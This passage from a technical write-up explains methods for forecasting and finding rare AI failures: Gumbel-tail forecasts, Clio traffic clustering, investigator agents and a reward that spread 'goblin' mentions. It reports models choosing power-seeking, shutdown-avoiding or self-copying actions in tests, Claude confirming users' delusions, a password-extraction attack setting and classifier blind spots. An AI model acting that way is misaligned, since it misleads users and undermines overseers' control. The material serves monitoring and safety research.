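Small changes in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the cutoff for the riskiest 0.1% of queries had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.29 instead of 0.13. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but ten is still a small sample.

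### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. It matters most when someone can find the worst query and repeat it.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the developer finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, the line reaches 0.1 at about 51,000 queries, so about one query in 51,000 should fail more than a tenth of the time.

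The *aggregate risk*, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. To forecast it, the researchers simulate elicitation probabilities, drawing the ordinary ones from the test results and the extreme ones from the line.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only about 0.05, but the hundred riskiest together give about a 36% chance of at least one failure, even if the other 9,900 never fail.

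### Tests on dangerous requests

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments large enough to contain rare failures but small enough to measure. They used an Anthropic model without the usual safety training to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each forecast, they drew 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and treated a much larger set as the deployment.

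Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within that sentence, rather than how often it gave harmful instructions in general. This probability can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling, but it excludes every other way of giving the same instructions.

As a comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the Gumbel-tail line depends only on the top ten. These were the average errors on a logarithmic scale, written as factors:

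| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of 47, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average factor of 47 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 2,500. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

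For a safety decision, underestimating risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. The log-normal fit was especially inaccurate for behaviour frequency because a modest error in the score causes a large error in the number of queries that exceed a threshold. In the worked example, a score error of 0.4 changes the frequency tenfold.

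More test queries helped the Gumbel-tail method but hardly helped the log-normal fit. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 140 to about 19. The log-normal fit's average error stayed above a factor of 100.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. The researchers drew at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 when assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. The method gave a warning in 75% of cases where some deployment query failed more than half the time but no test query did. This figure does not measure how often the method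 would give a false warning.

Sampling makes the test require much more computation. With 100 replies per query, 1,000 queries require 100,000 replies, and elicitation probabilities far below 1% will usually be estimated as zero, which leaves those queries without a usable score. Angell and colleagues propose their importance-sampling estimates as a way to obtain the probabilities with less computation. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. The results were good, but the random split could put paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

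An imprecise forecast can still be useful. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, with the aim of finding the more dangerous query. The forecasts chose correctly 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of over 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

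### Tests on system prompts for different uses

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on system prompts for different products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of them, covering 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, in 15 tones of voice. The researchers then gave the model 107 questions, each with two possible actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. Here, p was the probability that the model would choose the undesirable action with a given system prompt. A forecast therefore estimated the highest p among many products for the same question.

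The Gumbel-tail method's average error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. It underestimated the risk 24% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so about 90% of the time. But these average errors include cases in which some test prompt had already made the model prefer the undesirable action, which limited how wrong the forecast could be. In cases where no test prompt had done this, the average error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

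The researchers also averaged the model's choices over sets of ten questions, which should represent a general tendency better than one question does. On these and two similar combined measures, the log-normal fit had a slightly smaller average error than the Gumbel-tail method (0.06 against 0.07). But it still underestimated the risk about 80% of the time, compared with about 22% for the Gumbel-tail method.

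These are multiple-choice answers to invented questions, and a model might act differently in real work. Uses were also spread much more evenly than in real traffic. Each of the 21 fields supplied nearly 5% of the system prompts, so even a test of 100 prompts had more than a 99% chance of including any given field.

### From simulated deployments to real ones

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and none exceeded 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues note that the largest could have served as test sets themselves, so a developer who can run a test of that size does not need the forecast. They argue that forecasting for larger deployments requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. However, going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six factors of ten, and the experiments covered at most three. In the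 worked example, the forecast for a billion queries is 0.67, but it would be 0.88 if the riskiest 0.1% had begun at 0.02.

The experiments also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. A developer could take test queries from recent traffic, as in a replay, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries as they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as new queries arrive, which would shorten the extrapolation and account for some of these changes.

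### Why forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of the Gumbel-tail method mathematically. For the highest score in deployment, they found that

forecast − actual score ≈ T + C − G.

T is the error from the random positions of the top test scores. C depends on how the tail curves, and G depends on whether the test lacks a rare, high-risk group of queries. All three grow with the scale of the tail, but only C and G depend on its shape.

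On average, T makes the forecast too high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the method treats the top score as a one-in-1,000 event. The true rarity of that score varies from test to test, but averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score averages about one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the method assumes. The top ten scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so it overestimates how much risk rises with each tenfold increase in queries.

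The overestimate grows as the forecast extrapolates further. Suppose the tail in the worked example were perfectly straight and the true probability at 100,000 queries were 0.13. The average forecast score from tests of 1,000 queries would then correspond to a probability of about 0.24. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where a minority of forecasts were underestimates. A developer could reduce the bias by changing the assumed rarities, but individual forecasts would still vary.

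C can make the forecast too low if risk rises faster than a straight line beyond the test, or too high if risk levels off. G can only make the forecast too low.

The errors that lower the forecast can outweigh the bias from T on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment was only eight times as large as the test.

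Treating the usual overestimate as a safety margin would therefore be unwise. The experiments whose forecasts were mostly too high used queries or system prompts that a model had written from a few templates. Such sets probably contain fewer isolated groups than real traffic.

### A small use as a missing group

A small, unusual use can easily be a missing group. Its system prompt, documents and vocabulary affect all its queries, so their risk may be far above that of any other traffic, with no intermediate cases to fit the line to.

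The forecast can be badly wrong for the piano tuners' product, which has 0.01% of traffic and a 1% failure rate. Suppose the failures all come from questions about one historical tuning system, which the model almost always gets wrong. These questions make up 1% of the product's queries, or one in a million of all queries. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none from the piano tuners, and a 99.9% chance of containing none of these questions.

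Extending the line in the worked example to the rest of the traffic gives a forecast of one query in 2 trillion with an elicitation probability above 0.9. At a billion queries a day, that is one such query in nearly six years, but the actual number is about 1,000 a day.

For a group that makes up a share ε of traffic, the chance that m test queries miss it and n deployment queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

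This is close to 1 when ε is much smaller than 1/m but much larger than 1/n. With 1,000 queries in the test and a billion in deployment, that range includes groups that make up from about one query in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The forecast may still be right for such a group, since its queries may be no riskier than the rest, but the test provides no evidence about their risk.

If the test happens to include one of the dangerous questions, that question's score will be far above the other nine, and the forecast will jump to nearly 1. Two equally careful developers could therefore draw different random tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

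A more sophisticated curve would not solve this problem. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. Correcting the forecast by the average error in past cases doesn't help much either, because the size of the error depends on which group is missing.

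Testing each use separately helps here, as it does when the developer counts failures directly. A test of 300 queries from the piano tuners' product would probably include a question about the historical tuning system, and its elicitation probability would stand out. The developer could also fit a separate line for each use, then combine the forecasts according to each use's share of traffic. With a thousand uses and 1,000 queries from each, the developer would have to measure a million elicitation probabilities. Separate lines could still miss a group of queries spread across several uses.

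### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers' main method therefore lets each score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

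This method was tested mainly in two artificial settings. In the first, a system prompt gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were attacks optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

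Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical forecast went from being off by a factor of more than 50 to being off by a factor of less than 2. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. But both kinds of training cut the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the failure so improbable that the difference in forecast accuracy hardly matters.

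The second setting was a simple grid in which a software agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training on the task reduced it by a factor of 15. The new training was better only when the researchers also corrected each forecast for its average error, which raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

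Further experiments had mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a first attempt at the password game reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. After the researchers strengthened the system prompt and wrote new attacks, the factor was at least 131 at all four model sizes tested, up to 8 billion parameters. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempt ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

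The language-model experiments scored only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none. They have not tried the method on a frontier model, or on failures that develop over a long reply.

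The method also needs examples of the rare group during training. The new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds as those the models had trained on, including the optimised attacks and the trap-filled grids. To predict the piano tuners' failures this way, a developer would need a training set large enough to contain questions about the historical tuning system. The developer could then find the failure simply by asking the model those questions.

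## Searching live traffic for failures nobody has named

A developer can estimate or forecast a failure rate only after somebody has described the failure. Graders follow written instructions for known failures, such as calculator hacking, so they miss any new behaviour the instructions don't describe, however many responses they read.

A developer can ask a grader a vaguer question, such as whether anything is wrong with a reply. This will catch many faults, but not those that look harmless in a single reply. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare model outputs, describes a participant who asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. A grader that saw only one of these stories would have no reason to flag the names. The study's participants judged such patterns by impression, after reading anywhere from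 a handful of outputs to hundreds. Nobody can read a billion responses a day, so developers first use models to condense the traffic.

### From conversations to clusters

The usual method is to summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a version that Anthropic built for conversations with its model Claude. Most analysts who use Clio see only the group descriptions.

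Clio has a small, cheap model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For a large dataset, k can be many thousands.

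A larger model then labels the clusters. For each one, it reads 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the summaries in the cluster but not the ones outside it. It also groups the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to individual clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, with over 90% of that spent on the summaries.

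The question used to group conversations determines which patterns can show up. Conversations in which the model misused its browser may end up together if the question is whether the assistant did anything its user would not have expected, but they will be scattered among currency conversions, recipes and homework if the question is what the user wanted.

The analyst can then compare clusters by language, length, growth or anything else the logs record. Tamkin and colleagues used this to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the researchers examined the clusters where they differed. The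 classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The researchers did not need to suspect these weaknesses in advance. However, they treated Claude's ratings as correct, although these matched human ratings imperfectly (a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations).

Some differences between clusters will be due to chance. If an analyst compares 5,000 clusters before and after an update, with a test that wrongly flags about 5% of unchanged clusters, about 250 will seem to have changed even if none of them did. The analyst therefore needs to define the suspected pattern, give the definition to a grader, and count cases in conversations not used in the search. Tamkin and colleagues likewise treat Clio's output as a source of leads, and Anthropic does not automatically act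 against accounts based on a cluster.

### Clio's accuracy and its minimum group sizes

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The most common fault was omitting some topics from summaries of long conversations that covered several. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio formed its own small clusters and then assigned each to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was lower, at 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material.

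Each subject in the first set accounted for about 970 conversations, or 5% of the total. The test therefore shows that Clio can recover large topics. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would probably not have been in the test data.

Clio also has to protect users' privacy. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model removes any cluster whose description could identify someone. A check on 5,000 conversations found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions.

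Anthropic has not published the minimum sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also withhold their values of k, because these would help people work out how much coordinated abuse they could commit without forming their own cluster.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a result to particular accounts. In one investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. This was misuse by customers rather than a fault in the model, but like a cross-use behaviour, it could not be seen in any single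 conversation. Anthropic also ran Clio after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, because its staff doubted they had thought of every way this could go wrong.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic researchers later used Clio to study a less obvious harm, which they call disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own.

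The researchers began without fixed categories. A model summarised anything in a set of conversations that concerned users' control over their own lives, and the researchers clustered the summaries. They used these clusters and their own reasoning to define three kinds of risk. In reality distortion, the model may lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming a delusion. In value judgement distortion, the user leaves moral judgements to the model. In action distortion, the model makes personal decisions for the user or writes out what the user should say. The researchers mainly graded the *potential* for each, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They also graded circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as the user being in crisis.

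With the categories settled, they took 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service, all from one week in December 2025. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those that seemed irrelevant and left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe in every category. The last column applies the resulting rates to a service with 100 million conversations a day, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration:

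| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the figure was below 1%.

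The researchers then clustered descriptions of the behaviour in the graded conversations. In one cluster, Claude had told users over dozens of exchanges that family members, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it had written users' romantic messages for them and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Clustering also exposed a fault in the grader, which had placed a group of users who made Claude address them as "Master" in the category for users who treated Claude as an authority over them.

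A developer who looked only at poorly rated conversations could easily have missed these patterns. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got approving ratings more often than average.

The rates are less certain than the table suggests. To check the grader, Opus 4.5, one person labelled 50 conversations in seven categories, making 350 labels. The grader gave exactly the same severity 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the rate of 0.076% corresponds to only about 1,140 conversations. If the grader wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the study found. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out. Even if the grader made no errors on 50 sound conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high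 as 6%, by the rule of three.

Other errors make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded 12% of those that the full grader classed as moderate or severe in any category. Users who regret following Claude's advice may also never return to mention it. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates. The study gives good evidence that these patterns exist and are concentrated in personal conversations, but weaker evidence of how common the severe cases are.

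The researchers also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that conversations with the potential for disempowerment had become more common. The change in the mix of subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been rating their conversations. The researchers can't distinguish between these causes from the data.

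### Asking a model what has changed

A model can propose differences between two periods or two versions without clustering the traffic first. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a method for this, in which GPT-3 reads samples from two sets of text and proposes statements that are true more often of one set than of the other.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), a follow-up, addressed two practical problems. When two sets are much alike, random samples from them may not show GPT-3 any difference, so the researchers selected the texts that best represented the differences. GPT-3 also tended to make claims about a whole set, which nobody can check against a single text, so the researchers had it rewrite each claim. For instance, "the new replies are more flattering" might become "the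 reply praises the user's question". A second model can then check that statement against each text, and the developer can count how often it is true.

Suppose the statement is true of 40 in 1,000 replies from an old version of a model and 60 in 1,000 from a new one. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A model that proposes many differences will therefore produce some false leads, as a comparison of many clusters does. The developer should test the statement on new replies. With 10,000 from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so a true difference of two points would be clear. If both versions answer the same conversation prefixes, as in a replay, a change in users cannot cause the difference.

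This method is best suited to habits that appear in a fair share of replies. If a model reads 100 replies, there is only a 1% chance that they include a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. A slight shift, such as over-agreement rising from 2.0% to 2.2% of replies, would also be hard to detect, because 100 replies from each version would contain about two cases. The counting step can confirm a difference this small once someone proposes it, but the developer would need about 90,000 replies from each version for the gap to reach three standard errors.

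### Agents that create their own test cases

Clustering can reveal only what has already happened in the traffic. Investigator agents are models that set up new situations and test how another model behaves in them. Anthropic's *Petri*, released in 2025, uses an agent that holds long conversations with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. Petri then scores and summarises the transcripts for a researcher. In first tests on 14 models, it found problems such as deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

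Bloom, a companion tool, starts from a single behaviour that a researcher has described. It generates many scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, then measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report results for four behaviours in 16 models. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own labels, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. These results are encouraging, but a deliberately misaligned model is probably much easier to detect than an ordinary one with a fault that appears once in a million replies.

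Only Petri can find a failure that nobody has named, but it depends on the scenarios it starts from. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic has since connected the two tools, so a researcher can follow a wide search with a closer study of one behaviour. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

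Neither tool measures a rate in production traffic. If a behaviour occurs in 30% of Bloom's scenarios, but only one real request in 100,000 resembles them, the rate in production may be about 3 in a million. Developers can still use the known failures in the transcripts to estimate a grader's sensitivity. But generated failures may be more blatant than real ones, which would make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

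### How rare patterns disappear

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Each stage of Clio's process removes some of the evidence.

A fault can first be lost when a conversation is summarised. If a user spends an hour planning a trip and one reply contains an invented emergency number, a two-sentence summary of what the user wanted will probably not mention the number. Suppose a fault occurs in 200 of a million conversations and a tenth of the summaries of those 200 mention it, which leaves 20 mentions. If Clio's minimum were 50, it would drop the pattern even if all 20 summaries fell into one cluster. To reach 50 mentions, the fault would have to occur in 500 of the million conversations. Summarising ten million conversations would also produce enough mentions, and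 would cost about $4,900 at the 2024 prices.

Those mentions would still have to end up in the same cluster. K-means may spread them over clusters about travel, health and moving house, where they make up a small minority of the summaries. If the fault appears in 2% of a cluster's summaries, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 given to the labelling model will include it. Even if one does, the cluster's name will probably leave the fault out, because Clio's instructions call for a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

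In the disempowerment study, 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion produced 132 clusters, an average of about 55 conversations each. A pattern would have to occur in nearly 4 in 100,000 of the original conversations to fill a cluster of that size. At 100 million conversations a day, that is about 3,700 cases. A smaller group can sometimes appear in a cluster's description, however. The description of one cluster about role-play includes two users who briefly disclosed distress in their real lives.

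The minimum number of accounts in particular makes faults in small products hard to find. All the traffic from the beekeepers' service might reach the model through one company's account, so Clio would discard a cluster of the service's failures, however large. The published Clio results also exclude business customers. Anthropic does include some of their traffic in its safety investigations, where the minimum sizes do not apply.

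A developer can keep more of these patterns by filtering the traffic before clustering it, as Anthropic did when it ran Clio only on conversations in which Claude operated a computer. A fault that appears in 1% of those conversations might appear in only one in a million of all conversations, yet it could form its own cluster after filtering. The developer has to choose which conversations to search, but doesn't need to know what the fault is.

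### Estimating what remains unseen

After a search, a developer can estimate how much is left to find from the number of failure types that turned up exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version for cases where only some of the items matter, as with failures among mostly sound responses:

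rate of failures of unseen types ≈ U/n.

Here n is the number of responses examined and U is the number of failure types that appeared once.

Suppose an audit of 500,000 responses finds 60 failures, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type. The estimated rate of failures of types the audit missed is 12/500,000, or 2.4 in 100,000. The rate of all failures is 60/500,000, or 12 in 100,000, so about 20% of further failures would be of new types. At a billion responses a day, there would be about 120,000 failures a day, including about 24,000 of types the audit missed.

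To see why this works, imagine that each of the 60 failures in turn had been the last one found. In 12 of the 60 cases, it would have been new to the auditor. More formally, if type i occurs in a share pᵢ of responses, the chance of seeing it exactly once is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1).

This is also the expected combined rate of the types missing from a sample of n − 1 responses, because type i is missing from such a sample with probability (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). With 500,000 responses, the difference between n − 1 and n has no practical effect.

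The 20% is a rough figure because it rests on 60 failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 0.618/n, where n is the sample size. For a sample of 60 failures, that gives a typical error of up to 10 percentage points. The estimate also doesn't show how many types the unseen failures belong to or how serious they are.

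The method assumes that the responses are independent draws from the traffic the developer cares about. If one user asks the same question three times and gets the same unusual failure each time, that type of failure counts as seen three times instead of once, which makes the estimate too low. The developer can avoid this by drawing one response per user and adjusting for users who send more requests. If the model or its uses change after the audit, the estimate may no longer apply.

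The result also depends on how the auditor sorts failures into types. If the auditor decided that the 12 single failures were four types with three cases each, the estimate would drop from 20% to zero. Splitting the other failures more finely would raise it. The auditor should therefore settle the sorting rules before counting. False alarms also tend to raise the estimate, because an odd response that the auditor mistakes for a failure will often be the only one of its kind. If six of the 12 were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 6/54, or 11%.

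A developer can't get this estimate from clusters that have passed a privacy threshold. The threshold removes every type that appeared only once, so U would always be zero. Someone with access to the individual findings has to do the count.

Above all, the auditor has to recognise failures. An auditor who mistakes invented citations for real ones will not count them among the 60 failures or the 12 single cases, so the estimate will stay at 20% however many there are. The auditor will also miss faults that no single response reveals. A reply that agrees a little too readily looks sound by itself, so the auditor will not count it, even if the model has begun to do this in every product that uses it.

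## Linking one behaviour across many uses and tracing its cause

Counting how often a habit appears can reveal it even if it looks harmless in any one reply. A developer can count it in each use, compare the counts across uses and with an earlier version of the model, and then search the training process for the cause. OpenAI did this after its models began to mention goblins, and published its findings in April 2026.

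### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

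A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but it doesn't show how common they were. An increase from 4 replies to 11 is a 175% rise, as is one from 40,000 to 110,000. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate. The company did not find the habit especially alarming at the time, but looked at it again a few months later, when staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets ChatGPT users choose a style of reply. Each personality has its own system prompt, and the one called Nerdy told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between the two rates:

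(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI points out that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

The system prompt explained some of this, since it asked for playful language. But mentions were also increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personality. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a task, a scoring rule called a reward rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to replies containing either word.

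If goblins had no effect on the reward, it would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with goblins favoured in 16. A result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets. This is good evidence of a preference, though slightly weaker than the 1.3% suggests, because OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at the results.

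The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in replies without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per 1,000 replies with the prompt, they might rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per 1,000 without it. The second increase is a hundred times smaller and easy to overlook, but it applies to a much larger number of replies.

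OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Training rewards playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's replies in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

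OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the line, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

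OpenAI has strong evidence of where the habit was concentrated and which reward favoured it, but weaker evidence of how it spread, because it reports no experiment that repeated the training without that reward. Something else in the training could have raised both rates. If OpenAI had broken down the goblin mentions by personality in November, it might have found the cause in time to keep them out of GPT-5.5.

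### Pooling a faint shift

Goblins are easy to count because a word search finds them without a grader, and one personality used them heavily. A fainter change may not be concentrated in this way. Suppose a model serves 400 uses, and a developer checks 2,500 responses from each. After an update, the rate of a certain fault rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 responses in every use.

| | One use | All 400 uses |
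|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected faults at the old rate | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Expected faults at the new rate | 3.0 | 1,200 |
| Standard deviation at the old rate | 1.6 | 32 |
| Shift, in standard deviations | 0.3 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in a count, is roughly the square root of the expected count. Pooling 400 uses therefore multiplies the shift by 400 but the standard deviation by only 20. A shift of about 0.3 standard deviations in each use, too small to detect, becomes a shift of 6.3 in the pooled count, which chance alone would almost never produce.

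A separate alarm for each use would not make the change clear. If each alarm went off at seven or more faults, about 13 of the 400 would go off after the update, compared with about six if nothing had changed. The people responsible for each of those 13 products would see only their own alarm, which would look like the result of an unlucky week.

The figure of 6.3 is correct only if the developer knows the old rate exactly, perhaps from a long record of earlier traffic. If the old rate comes from another sample of a million responses, that sample also varies by chance, so the shift falls to 200/√(1,000 + 1,200), or about 4.3 standard deviations. That is still clear evidence of a change, but it leaves less margin for other sources of error.

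### When pooling misleads

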